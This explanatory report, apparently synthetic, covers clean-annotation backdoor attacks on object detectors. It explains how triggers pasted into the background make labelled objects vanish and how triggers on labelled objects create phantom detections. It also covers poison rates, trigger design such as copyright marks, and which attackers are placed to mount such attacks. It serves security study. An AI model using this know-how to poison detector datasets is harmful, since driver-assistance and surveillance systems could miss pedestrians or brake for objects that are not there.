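# Clean-annotation backdoors in object detectors: poisoning the images while every box and class label stays correct

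## What does it mean to backdoor a detector without touching its annotations?

An object detector is a neural network that marks the objects in an image with rectangular boxes and names the class of each one. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians and other cars, and surveillance systems use them to find people. Detectors are trained on photographs that people have annotated with these boxes and class names. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The detector performs normally until a certain pattern or object, called the trigger, comes into view, and then it makes the mistake the attacker chose.

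In a clean-annotation attack, the attacker changes only training images, and every box and class label stays correct for the image as supplied. Many papers call this "clean-label". For example, a street photograph in the training set might show two pedestrians, a parked car and a blank wall on which the attacker has pasted a small square of coloured noise. The annotation file lists two boxes for the class "person" and one for "car", and each box fits its object. An inspector who compares the file with the picture finds nothing to correct, because the dataset has no class for walls or squares of noise. Yet training on enough pictures like this one can produce a detector that fails to report a pedestrian who carries the same square. If the attacker also deletes, moves, adds or renames boxes, the attack is label-changing, which papers call "dirty-label".

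### How a list of boxes becomes training examples

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, a paper on backdoors in detectors, write the output of a detector f for an image x as a set of M predictions:

f(x) = {(b₁, y₁, s₁), …, (b_M, y_M, s_M)}

Each b is a box (the position of its top-left corner, its width and its height), each y is a class, and each s is a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users normally ignore boxes whose score is below a threshold, often 0.5. The annotation of a training image is the same kind of list without the scores.

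The annotation lists only the objects, but the detector must also learn to report nothing on the wall, the road or the sky. Training software therefore compares predictions or regions with the listed boxes. Those that match a box become positive examples, and those that match none become background examples, for which the correct answer is "no object". No annotator draws the background examples, which far outnumber the positive ones, and some of them contain the square of noise on the wall.

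Most matching rules rely on intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes are each 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000 in total, so their IoU is one third.

One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass over the image. The best-known family began with Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, whose title gave it the name YOLO. Their network divides the image into a grid, 7 by 7 cells in their experiments, and every cell predicts two boxes. The cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Each predicted box carries a confidence C, and training pushes C towards Pr(object) × IoU, where the IoU compares the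 predicted box with the annotated one. Where there is no object, that target is zero. In the street photograph three of the 98 predicted boxes are responsible for an object, and the other 95 enter the loss (the quantity that training reduces) through the term

L_noobj = 0.5 × Σ C²

For a cell that covers only wall, the class and position parts of the loss drop out, and the network learns only to give a confidence of zero. Redmon and colleagues reduced the weight of this term to 0.5 because the many empty cells often overpowered the few that held objects. The matching rules have since changed. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the paper for the current version, describes a rule that looks for candidate positions inside each annotated box. Under the older form of that rule, the smallest objects could contain no candidates, so the network learned nothing from their boxes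 even when they were correct. YOLO26 now guarantees these objects some candidates. The same paper calls YOLO the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors in industry.

Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the first stage scores nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each of roughly 2,400 positions, or about 21,600 anchors per image. The score measures "objectness", which is whether an anchor belongs to any listed class rather than to the background. An anchor is a positive example if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7 or is the highest of any anchor for that box. It is a background example if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Anchors in between, such as the shifted box above, contribute nothing to training. Because background anchors outnumber positive ones,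 Ren and colleagues trained on a sample of 256 anchors per image, at most half of them positive. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3. If the first stage gives a region a low objectness score, the second stage may never classify it.

Transformer detectors do without grids and anchors. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first of them, DETR. It always makes a fixed number of predictions, far more than an image usually has objects. Training pads the annotation list with "no object" entries until it is as long as the list of predictions, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total error in class and position. DETR is trained to match each prediction paired with a real box to that box, and to label all the others "no object", with a tenth of the normal weight because there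 are so many of them. A background example in DETR is therefore a prediction left unpaired with a real box and has no fixed place in the image, but the wall still must not produce a detection. According to Jocher and colleagues, faster descendants of DETR have narrowed the accuracy gap with convolutional detectors on standard benchmarks.

### Measuring a detector and measuring an attack

The standard measure of accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the annotated box passes a threshold. Ranking all detections of one class by confidence gives a curve of precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found). The area under that curve is the average precision for the class, and mAP is the mean over classes. Some papers use a single IoU threshold of 0.5. Others average over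 thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower scores for the same detector, so the two kinds of score are not comparable. On COCO, a benchmark with 118,000 training images and about seven objects per image, the YOLO26 models have averaged scores between 40.9 and 57.5.

The poison rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered. One per cent of COCO is 1,180 pictures.

The attack success rate is the share of triggers placed at test time that produce the intended result. It depends on what counts as a fair trial. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, one of the main papers on clean-annotation attacks, tested disappearance by pasting a trigger at the centre of an object and checking whether its box vanished. They used only objects that the same detector had found and classified correctly without the trigger. Each object's box also had to be at least five times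 as wide and five times as high as the trigger, so that the patch covered no more than 4% of the box and could not succeed merely by hiding the object. As a control, they showed the same triggers to a detector trained on clean data, since a patch that confuses any detector could otherwise pass for a successful backdoor.

### Three goals, and how changed labels serve them

Most attacks on detectors have had one of three goals. In a disappearance attack (also called "cloaking" or ODA), the detector fails to report an object that carries the trigger. In a generation attack (OGA), it reports an object of a chosen class where there is only a trigger. In a misclassification attack, it reports the object that carries the trigger as a class the attacker chose. A disappearance attack on a self-driving car could keep it from braking for a pedestrian, and a generation attack could cause an emergency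 stop at full speed on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) split disappearance further into targeted attacks, which remove objects of one class, and untargeted attacks, which remove any object with a trigger on it. They also point out that disappearance is a special case of misclassification in which the chosen class is "background". This view is helpful because most detectors either have an explicit background class or treat a box with uniformly low class scores as background.

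An attacker who can edit annotations can pursue each goal directly. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) showed how in *BadDet*, using a small chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the chosen class. For generation, they pasted the trigger at a random spot and added a "person" box of 30 by 60 pixels around it, so a piece of empty road could become a positive example. For misclassification, they pasted the trigger in the top-left corner of every object of another class and changed the class name to "person", leaving the coordinates alone. A "global" variant put one trigger in the corner of the image and renamed every object in it. For disappearance, they pasted the trigger on each person and deleted that person's box, so a visible person became a background example.

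At poison rates of 10% to 30%, success rates on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, were 95% to 98% for generation, 59% to 88% for misclassification of the object under the trigger, and 55% to 80% for disappearance. Chan and colleagues took the difference to mean that learning that a trigger cancels an object's features is harder for a network than learning the trigger's own features. The disappearance triggers succeeded less than 5% of the time on clean detectors, so the patches were not simply covering people up.

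In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) extended disappearance attacks to objects of every class. They pasted a white patch, a tenth the width and height of the object's box, on randomly selected objects in 5% of the training data, and set the width and height of those objects' boxes to zero. The centre point and class name stayed in the file, but a box with no area overlaps nothing, so the annotation was effectively gone.

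The two papers measured disappearance differently. In one of the experiments by Chan and colleagues, with Faster R-CNN on the 20-class benchmark PASCAL VOC, the triggers cut average precision for "person" from 76.6 to 27.1, but mAP over all classes fell only from 76.7 to 74.5 because one class in twenty has little effect on the mean. Luo and colleagues attacked all classes at once and reported that the mAP of Faster R-CNN on COCO fell from 36.9 on clean test images to 10.6 on images in which every object carried a trigger. Adding the triggers lowered a clean detector's mAP only from 37.4 to 35.2. This is strong evidence that the backdoor did damage, but weaker evidence that objects disappeared, because, as Dunnett and colleagues object, mAP also drops when a detector reports an object twice, misplaces its box or confuses its class. They found duplicate and phantom boxes when they inspected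 this attack.

In all of these cases, the detector learns the backdoor from false labels. The training data repeatedly pairs the trigger with the output the attacker wants, so the detector learns to associate the two through ordinary training. An attacker who must leave the labels unchanged can't use this method.

### A strict definition

Cheng and colleagues call an attack clean-label only if it leaves every annotation file unchanged and the number of objects visible in each image matches the number listed in its file.

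The first condition rules out everything Chan and Luo and their colleagues did, but it does little without the second. Suppose an attacker leaves the street photograph's annotation file unchanged and pastes a realistic cut-out of a third pedestrian, holding the trigger, on the wall. The annotation is now wrong because it omits a visible person. Painting over the parked car would also make it wrong, because it would still list a car that can no longer be seen. Either edit would have the same effect as changing the labels.

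Counting objects is still a slightly too weak test if taken literally, because an attacker could replace a labelled dog with a picture of a cat without changing the count, making the class label wrong. The condition surely means that each box and class label must be correct for the image as supplied, and this report uses "clean-annotation" in that sense from here on. The image-scaling attack associated with *TransCAB* (2022) remains a borderline case, because a large picture shows different content once software shrinks it for training.

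In the reverse case, the attacker falsifies only the labels and leaves the images untouched. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) developed this approach for image classifiers, and Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) developed it for detectors in *CIS-BA*.

Papers use "clean-label" so loosely that readers can learn little about an attack from the term alone. Zhao and colleagues list the attack of Luo and colleagues among those that assume clean labels, although it shrinks boxes to nothing. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups clean-label attacks with "feature collision", which manipulates a network's internal representation of an image. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes the method of Cheng and colleagues in those terms, but that method pastes a ready-made patch without optimising anything.

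How much an attacker gains by keeping the annotations correct probably depends on the scene. Cheng and colleagues argue that a human inspector can easily spot a file whose object count disagrees with the picture. Luo and colleagues argue that the boxes missing because of their own attack would arouse no suspicion, since annotators often miss boxes, especially in crowded images. Neither group tested its claim on actual inspectors. Some COCO training images contain as many as 63 objects, and most people would overlook one missing box there, but they would notice a lone stop sign without a box. An added box with nothing in it, such as a "person" box on an empty road, looks like an error in any scene. Correct annotations pass all of these inspections. They also pass an automatic check that compares labels with the output of a trusted detector, as long as the patch does not disturb that detector.

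### Who could do this, and what they would need to know

Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter some share of the training images but knows nothing about the network or the training procedure. Parsons and Li, who work on detectors for LiDAR (laser scans of a scene, in place of camera images), argue that a realistic attacker can access the scenes but not the annotations. This is because projects that collect annotations from crowds or outside firms review them for inconsistencies, and companies that record and annotate their own driving data tightly control the labelling. The argument is plausible, but it does not hold for a firm that outsources only its labelling, which is the case Zhao and colleagues exploit.

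The best-placed attacker is a data supplier who sells or publishes a finished dataset. The supplier has the images and boxes, can choose which images to alter, and knows the exact poison rate, at least if the buyer adds no other data. Cheng and colleagues reproduce this position in their experiments. Their procedure for placing triggers in the background uses the existing boxes to keep patches off labelled objects. A supplier could also falsify labels, but would choose a clean-annotation attack to get past the customer's checks.

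An attacker who contributes photographs before anyone has annotated them doesn't need access to the annotations. The victim's own annotators will complete the poisoned example by drawing correct boxes around the two pedestrians and the car in the street photograph and ignoring the square on the wall. The attacker does need a fair guess at what the annotators will box, which depends on the dataset's list of classes. A poster on a wall, for example, is background in one dataset and a labelled object in another. For a generation attack, the attacker must also know that the chosen class is on the list, because a trigger pasted on an object that nobody labels cannot become part of a positive example. Contributing enough pictures is also hard, because 50 photographs make up only 0.04% of a collection the size of COCO.

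An attacker whose images a company scrapes from the web has even less control. This attacker can publish altered pictures but can't control which of them the company collects, what share of the training set they make up, or whether the company crops or compresses them before training. The attacker would also have to guess which classes the company is interested in, perhaps from its products. Chan, Luo, Cheng and their respective colleagues all set the share of poisoned images themselves, so their success rates are not estimates of how often this kind of attack would work.

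An attacker may even be able to poison a dataset without handling its files. Parsons and Li imagine one who attaches an inconspicuous object to cars where data-collection vehicles regularly pass, then lets the company collecting the data record and label the scenes itself. They simulated this by inserting points into existing laser scans, and they leave open whether it works with a physical object.

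Some recent work assumes an attacker with much more control. Dunnett and colleagues let the attacker change the training loss, as a dishonest cloud provider or the publisher of a pre-trained model might. Success under that assumption is not evidence that poisoned images alone would be enough.

To use the backdoor, the attacker must later place the trigger in front of the deployed detector's camera, on a jacket, a road sign or a wall, where they no longer control its apparent size or viewing angle. Liu and colleagues mainly criticize earlier attacks on transformer detectors for not dealing with this problem, because those attacks pasted triggers digitally at fixed places.

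## Why do triggers pasted in the background make objects disappear?

A detector also learns from what an annotation file leaves out. In the street photograph, everything outside the three boxes counts as background, including the square of noise on the wall. Each training pass over the picture therefore adjusts the network towards reporting nothing where the square is. Leaving the square out of the file is correct, but if the same square appears on enough walls, roads and skies, the network may learn to associate it with the absence of objects. It may then be less likely to detect a pedestrian with the square on their jacket. Cheng and colleagues built their disappearance attack on this idea.

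### What a missing label means in training

Researchers had already studied this property of detectors for a different reason, which is that annotators miss objects. Training treats a missed pedestrian as background, just as it does a bare wall. *SparseDet* (2022) explains that a region around an unlabelled object has a low IoU with every annotated box, so training penalises the detector for detecting a real object. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) shows examples of people without boxes in both PASCAL VOC and COCO. It argues that labels in such datasets are usually right but that a missing label is poor evidence of background, a difference the standard loss ignores.

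In that research the omissions are errors, and the training data contains plenty of evidence against them. For every person COCO's annotators missed, the detector trains on many others with correct boxes. The poisoned dataset has no such counterexamples for the noise square, because every copy of it lies in the background. Methods that repair missing labels would probably leave the attack intact. *SparseDet*, for example, does not treat an unboxed region as background if it scores high for objectness. A patch of noise on a wall would rarely score high, so it would correctly remain a background example.

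### The no-object loss in different detectors

In the original YOLO, the part of the loss that deals with background is, in full,

L_noobj = λ_noobj × Σ_i Σ_j 1_ij^noobj × (C_ij − Ĉ_ij)²

Here i runs over the S × S cells of the grid, and j runs over the B boxes that each cell predicts. C_ij is the confidence that the network gives to box j of cell i, and Ĉ_ij is its target. The indicator 1_ij^noobj equals 1 if the box is not responsible for any object and 0 otherwise, so the sum skips the boxes that should detect something. With a weight λ_noobj of 0.5 and a target of zero, the term becomes the 0.5 × Σ C² of the previous section, whose derivative with respect to each C is C. Training therefore strongly lowers a cell's confidence in the patch when it is 0.4, but barely changes it once it has reached 0.01.

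Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, changed the form of this term but kept its effect. Their network outputs an unbounded number z, called a logit, and converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for a background box becomes −ln(1 − C), and its derivative with respect to z is again C. Boxes with no assigned object add nothing to the class and position losses. The YOLOv3 that Cheng and colleagues attacked predicts on three grids, of 40 by 40, 80 by 80 and 160 by 160 cells. At three boxes per cell, as in Redmon and Farhadi's design, that makes 100,800 boxes per image, while an average COCO image has seven objects. Almost all boxes in training are therefore background examples, and only a small fraction of them cover a patch. Dunnett and colleagues think this dilution explains why disappearance is harder to implant than misclassification.

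Cheng and colleagues describe the confidence score as a property of the whole YOLO family, but YOLOv8, one of the four detectors they attacked, doesn't have one. According to MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv8*, the documentation of an open-source library of YOLO models, YOLOv8 outputs only class scores and box positions, with no separate objectness output or objectness loss. For a background example, the target for every class score is zero, so on COCO, training on a patch on a wall pushes down 80 class scores instead of one confidence score. A box with uniformly low class scores still never becomes a detection, so the attack doesn't require a separate confidence score.

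In Faster R-CNN the first stage, called the region proposal network, has its own version. Its loss for an image is

L = (1/N_cls) × Σ_i L_cls(p_i, p_i*) + λ × (1/N_reg) × Σ_i p_i* × L_reg(t_i, t_i*)

Here p_i is the predicted probability that anchor i contains an object, and p_i* is the correct value, 1 for a positive anchor and 0 for a background one. L_cls is the logarithmic loss for that prediction, and L_reg measures the error between the predicted box t_i and the annotated box t_i*. N_cls is 256, the number of anchors in the sample, N_reg is about 2,400, the number of anchor positions, and λ is a weight of 10 that roughly balances the two terms. For an anchor over the patch, p_i* is zero, so the L_reg term drops out and only −ln(1 − p_i)/256 remains. Training again lowers the score of whatever the anchor covers. But Ren and colleagues sample only 256 of roughly 21,600 anchors, so most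 anchors that cover a patch contribute nothing on a given pass through the image.

The second stage of Faster R-CNN also sorts regions into objects and background by overlap, so the network could learn about the patch in either stage. Research on missing labels suggests the second. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) reports that leaving real objects unlabelled when training the first stage made little difference to the detector's accuracy, and that most of the effect came from the second-stage classifier. In *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) also describe two-stage detectors as more robust to missing labels than one-stage detectors. However, these findings concern objects with many correctly labelled counterparts, so they may not apply to a patch that is always background.

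DETR has an explicit "no object" class, written ∅. When training pairs a prediction with one of the ∅ entries that pad the annotation list, the loss for it is

−0.1 × ln p(∅)

where p(∅) is the probability that the network gives to "no object", and 0.1 is the reduced weight of these predictions. Because the probabilities of all classes and ∅ add up to one, raising p(∅) lowers the probability of every real class.

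The loss depends less directly on the patch in DETR than in the other detectors. A YOLO cell or a Faster R-CNN anchor on the wall always covers the same part of the image, so its loss depends directly on what the patch looks like. A DETR prediction has no fixed location and can draw on the whole image. Some of the unpaired predictions may use information from the patch, but the loss doesn't require any of them to.

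### From the wall to the pedestrian

To see how training with triggers pasted in the background could hide an object, suppose a detector computes its confidence logit by adding contributions from features in the image. A pedestrian contributes +3, which gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 0.95, so the detector reports the box. After training on the poisoned images, the trigger contributes −5. When the pedestrian carries the trigger, the pedestrian still contributes +3, but the trigger lowers the logit to 3 − 5 = −2 and the confidence to about 0.12. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detector drops the box.

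Low loss on the training images does not guarantee that a trigger will make an object disappear. Cheng and colleagues place triggers at random but reject any position that touches an annotated box or another trigger. They avoid the boxes to protect the detector's accuracy on clean images, and they keep triggers apart so that each has its full effect. Because triggers never touch the boxes, no training image shows a labelled object with a trigger on it, and the loss does not depend on how the network would respond to one.

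To see how much freedom this leaves, suppose a bare wall contributes −4 in the same invented detector. The table compares three values the trigger might have after training.

| Trigger's contribution | Confidence on the wall | Loss on the wall | Confidence on the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.95 |
| −2 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.73 |
| −5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.12 |

All three detectors are right about the wall, with losses close to zero, but only the last has a working backdoor. Moving the trigger's contribution from −2 to −5 reduces the loss by only about 0.002, so training on a bare wall does little to push it that far. Patches should have more effect when they land on clutter that the detector partly mistakes for an object, or when they appear early in training, before the network has learned to give background low confidence. This is an inference from the formulas,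 since Cheng and colleagues did not vary the kind of background they pasted triggers on.

The loss function may also matter. Dunnett and colleagues point out that some detectors, including FCOS and DINO (a descendant of DETR), use focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. A patch on a plain wall is a very easy background example, so focal loss should weaken its influence further. Redmon and Farhadi tried focal loss in YOLOv3 but left it out because it lowered mAP by about two points.

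There are two reasons to expect the detector to carry the association over to objects. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so its early layers respond to the trigger in much the same way on a wall and on a jacket. The trigger also never overlaps a labelled object in training, which is unusual for something in the background. In a dataset that doesn't label lamp posts, for example, many images still show people standing partly behind one, in boxes labelled "person". The network can learn from these images that a lamp post is unrelated to whether a person is there, but it has no such examples for the trigger.

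However, a real detector does not have to add up evidence as the invented one does. A deep network could instead learn to treat a noise patch surrounded by brick or sky as background, and one surrounded by a jacket as part of the jacket. Dunnett and colleagues do assume, in the mathematical analysis of their own attack, that the trigger's features are added to the object's, but they offer that analysis as an aid to intuition, and their attack also changes the training loss.

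The network also has to learn how far a patch's effect reaches. In the street photograph, it must detect the parked car despite the patch on the wall nearby, so predicting no objects whenever a patch appears anywhere would raise the loss. Each position in Faster R-CNN's first stage takes in a region 171 or 228 pixels across, depending on the underlying network, which is often large enough to include a neighbouring patch. Training should therefore favour suppressing detections only near the patch. This would suit Cheng and colleagues' test, which put the trigger at the centre of each object, because in YOLO the cell containing an object's centre detects it. A trigger far from the centre, such as on a pedestrian's shoe, might be less effective.

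Whether the attack works depends on how trained detectors respond when they process the combination for the first time, and none of these considerations determines that.

### The experiment on COCO

Cheng and colleagues trained four detectors on COCO's training images and tested them on its 5,000 validation images. The trigger was a small square of coloured noise, made by enlarging a 4-by-4 grid of random values. They pasted five fully opaque copies into the background of every poisoned image and changed none of the annotations. They used the test described earlier, with a trigger at the centre of each object and a clean detector as the control.

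| Detector | Images poisoned | Objects that disappeared | Same test, clean detector | mAP, clean detector | mAP, poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 44.3 | 43.6 |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 39.9 | 39.1 |

The patches removed few objects from clean detectors, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the patch hides or disturbs objects for any detector. With YOLOv3, for instance, the same patches removed 6.6% of objects from the clean detector and 93.5% from the poisoned one. So detectors can apply the association they learned from background to objects, even without training images that demonstrate it. The poisoned detectors also lost less than one point of mAP on clean test images, too little for an owner to notice a problem from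 accuracy alone.

The four success rates can't be compared directly because the detectors were trained with different amounts of poisoned data. The two YOLO models had 10% of their training images poisoned, which is 11,800 images and 59,000 patches. Faster R-CNN and DETR had all of them poisoned, with 590,000 patches, and still lost fewer objects. In a further series of experiments, Cheng and colleagues poisoned every image and removed 99.5% of objects. They don't name the detector, but it was almost certainly YOLOv3, because one result in that series has the same success rate and mAP as the YOLOv3 entry above. At the same poisoning rate, the attack removed 77.0% of objects from Faster R-CNN and 50.7% from DETR.

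For the last two detectors, the experiment shows that the attack is possible in principle but gives little evidence of how practical it is. Cheng and colleagues report results for these detectors only with patches pasted into every picture, which requires an attacker to control the whole dataset.

The loss functions suggest possible reasons for the gap between detectors. YOLOv3 includes nearly every background box in its loss on every pass, Faster R-CNN samples a small fraction of its anchors, and DETR gives "no object" a tenth of the normal weight and ties none of its predictions to the patch. The order of the results fits these differences, but it would also fit others, such as DETR's ability to use the rest of the image to recognise a partly covered object. Separating these explanations would require changing one component at a time, for example by training the same Faster R-CNN with a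 larger sample of anchors.

An object's box must be at least five times as wide and five times as high as the trigger, so the success rates describe only large, clearly visible objects. With the default 30 by 30 pixel trigger in the further experiments, the box must measure at least 150 by 150 pixels. That excludes distant pedestrians and most objects in a crowded scene. The success rates don't show how well the attack works on small objects, which are harder to detect anyway.

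Since "background" excludes every class, the attacker does not have to choose which class to hide. The same trigger removes people, cars and dogs, whereas the label-changing disappearance attack of Chan and colleagues worked on a single class. To test whether the effect was specific to COCO, Cheng and colleagues trained a detector on poisoned COCO images and ran it, without further training, on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. There, 97.5% of the objects with triggers disappeared. The triggers were again digital patches, so this is evidence that the backdoor works in unfamiliar scenes, but not that it works with a printed pattern in front of a camera.

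### Where the confidence falls, and how soon

A high success rate means that boxes vanish but doesn't show where in the network they are lost, so Cheng and colleagues drew heat maps of the detectors' internal scores. They plotted the confidence in each cell of the 40-by-40 grid for YOLOv3, and the first stage's score for "object" across the image for Faster R-CNN. They compared a clean and a poisoned detector, each with and without a trigger on the object.

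In both architectures, the poisoned detector's score at the object dropped markedly when the trigger was present, which fits the proposed mechanism well. In YOLOv3, the maps show that the network became less confident that anything was there, so uncertainty about the object's class alone doesn't explain the missing box. In Faster R-CNN, the score dropped in the first stage, which *Soft Sampling* found to be largely insensitive to missing labels. The patch probably still affected this stage because, unlike an unlabelled pedestrian, it has no labelled counterparts to offset it.

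The maps are only illustrations, and Cheng and colleagues give no average drop in objectness over many objects. They drew no maps for YOLOv8, which has no objectness score to plot, or for DETR, where the attack was weakest and examining the model's internals would have been most useful. For Faster R-CNN, a map of the first stage cannot show whether the second stage also learned the association.

They also measured the attacks' success rates on YOLOv3 after every epoch (a full pass through the training data). The rate for making objects disappear was already very high after the first epoch. The rate for making the detector report an object that wasn't there took somewhat longer to rise. They argue that background consists largely of simple textures, such as brick, plain sky and calm water, which a network learns easily. A good trigger is easy to learn for the same reason, so the network can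 quickly group the two together. Linking a patch to a particular class takes longer because a class depends on more abstract features.

This is plausible, but two other things may contribute to the early result. First, one epoch at a poison rate of 10% already includes 59,000 patches, which is a lot of exposure. Second, the detector is still poor after one epoch. The test uses only objects it has already detected, but many of those detections are probably just above the threshold, so a small drop in confidence is enough to lose them. In the invented example, a trigger that contributes −2 fails against a pedestrian who contributes +3 but succeeds against one who contributes +1, since the confidence then falls from 0.73 to 0.27. Testing a clean detector after the same single epoch would show how much of the early success comes from weak detections.

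### Changing the trigger's size, pattern, opacity and number

In further experiments, Cheng and colleagues changed one property of the attack at a time. The baseline attack put five opaque noise patches, each 30 by 30 pixels, in every training image.

| Property changed | Setting | Objects that disappeared | mAP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in pixels | 30 × 30 | 99.5% | 43.5 |
| | 20 × 20 | 97.7% | 43.2 |
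| | 10 × 10 | 97.9% | 42.1 |
| Pattern | Noise | 99.5% | 43.5 |
| | Copyright mark | 99.4% | 43.6 |
| | Melon | 96.8% | 42.4 |
| Opacity | 100% | 99.5% | 43.4 |
| | 80% | 98.3% | 42.6 |
| | 50% | 98.7% | 42.3 |
| Patches per image | 5 | 99.5% | 43.4 |
| | 2 | 98.8% | 43.0 |
| | 1 | 99.3% | 42.7 |

Changing the trigger's size, transparency or pattern made little difference. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, a ninth of the original area, still removed 97.9% of objects, and half-transparent patches removed 98.7%. The small effect of the pattern supports the mechanism, because if the network learns "background" from where the patch appears, any design should work as long as the network can recognise it. A copyright mark is a more worrying trigger than a square of noise because people expect to see one on a photograph and would have no reason to remove the picture.

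These results offer an attacker only limited reassurance, because they all come from a dataset in which every image was poisoned. Success was between 96.8% and 99.5% throughout, which left almost no room for one setting to do better than another. Even one patch per image adds up to 118,000 patches in 118,000 images, twice as many as in the main YOLOv3 experiment, which had five patches in each of 11,800 images. The experiments leave open whether a single faint patch per image would be enough at a poison rate of 10%. There is a limit to how far the poisoning can be reduced, because even with five opaque patches per image, the attack lost more than half of its success when the poison rate fell to 1%.

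The two trigger sizes may also have been tested on different sets of objects. If the five-times rule applied in this comparison too, the 30-pixel trigger was tested only on objects at least 150 pixels across, while the 10-pixel trigger could also go on objects as small as 50 pixels. Detectors often miss smaller objects more easily, so these objects may have raised the smaller trigger's success rate.

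In each of these runs, the trigger was the same size in training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can choose a small trigger, but not that a detector trained on one size will respond to another. A real patch on a jacket looks larger as the wearer approaches the camera. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger with the object, the attack's success on Faster R-CNN fell from 62% to 38%.

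## Why do triggers pasted on labelled objects make the detector see objects that are not there?

The same square of noise has the opposite effect if the attacker pastes it on labelled objects instead of walls. Suppose the attacker puts the square at the centre of every hair dryer in the training set. Every box and label is still correct, but the network never trains on a hair dryer without the square, or on a square without a hair dryer, so it may learn to treat the square as evidence of a hair dryer. It may then draw a box around a square on an empty wall. Cheng and colleagues built their generation attack on this idea.

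### The loss for a labelled object

In the original YOLO, two parts of the loss deal with what is inside an annotated box:

L_obj = Σ_i Σ_j 1_ij^obj × (C_ij − Ĉ_ij)²

L_cls = Σ_i 1_i^obj × Σ_c (p_i(c) − p̂_i(c))²

The indicator 1_ij^obj equals 1 if box j of cell i is responsible for an object, and 1_i^obj equals 1 if cell i contains an object's centre. The target confidence Ĉ_ij is the IoU between the predicted and annotated boxes, whereas for background it was zero. In the second formula, p_i(c) is the network's probability for class c, and its target p̂_i(c) is 1 for "hair dryer" and 0 for the other 79 COCO classes. The first term trains the network to detect an object, and the second trains it to classify that object. A phantom hair dryer appears only if both the confidence and the "hair dryer" probability are high. The object's centre is a good place for the patch because the cell there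 is responsible for the object.

The other detectors have equivalent loss terms. YOLOv3 uses the logarithmic loss −ln C for a responsible box. YOLOv8 uses the class score to indicate both whether an object is present and what it is. Faster R-CNN's first stage adds −ln(p_i)/256 to the loss for each positive anchor it samples, and its second stage learns the class. DETR applies a loss of −ln p(hair dryer), at full weight, to the prediction it pairs with the hair dryer's box.

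In the invented detector of the previous section, a bare wall gave a logit of −4. Suppose the logit now measures the evidence for a hair dryer, and training brings it to +5, a confidence of 0.993, for every hair dryer with a square on it. Many combinations of contributions from the object and the trigger can produce that logit.

| Hair dryer's contribution | Trigger's contribution | Training loss | Confidence, trigger on a wall | Confidence, hair dryer without trigger |
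|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.993 |
| +2 | +3 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| −1 | +6 | 0.007 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the trigger raises the wall's score from −4 to +2, and the detector reports a hair dryer that isn't there. The training loss is the same in every row, so it doesn't favour any of them. The outcome probably depends on which cue the network learns first. That is likely to be the square, because it always looks the same, whereas hair dryers vary in shape, colour and angle, and a hand often covers part of them.

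The generation attack has an advantage over the disappearance attack during training. The disappearance attack pastes the trigger on background, such as a bare wall, which the detector usually gets right already, so the loss is small and training does little to link the trigger to the prediction. The generation attack pastes the trigger on a labelled object, such as a hair dryer. If the detector can't yet recognise the object, the loss is large, and relying on the trigger is an easy way to reduce it.

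### The hair-dryer experiment

Cheng and colleagues put a noise patch on every hair dryer in COCO's training images. Hair dryers are so rare in COCO that this altered only 0.16% of the images, about 190. At test time they pasted triggers where the same detector had reported nothing, and counted a success if it then predicted a hair dryer box around the trigger. Several boxes around one trigger counted as one success.

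| Detector | Triggers that produced a hair dryer | Same test, clean detector | mAP, clean detector | mAP, poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 99.1% | 0% | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| YOLOv8 | 96.3% | 0% | 53.9 | 53.4 |
| DETR | 94.2% | 0% | 39.9 | 39.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 91.9% | 0.4% | 40.3 | 40.2 |

The clean detectors almost never detected the patch as a hair dryer, so the poisoned detectors learned the association from the 190 pictures. Heat maps of the poisoned detectors support this. A trigger on the background raised YOLOv3's score for the target class at that spot, and also raised the "object" score in the first stage of Faster R-CNN.

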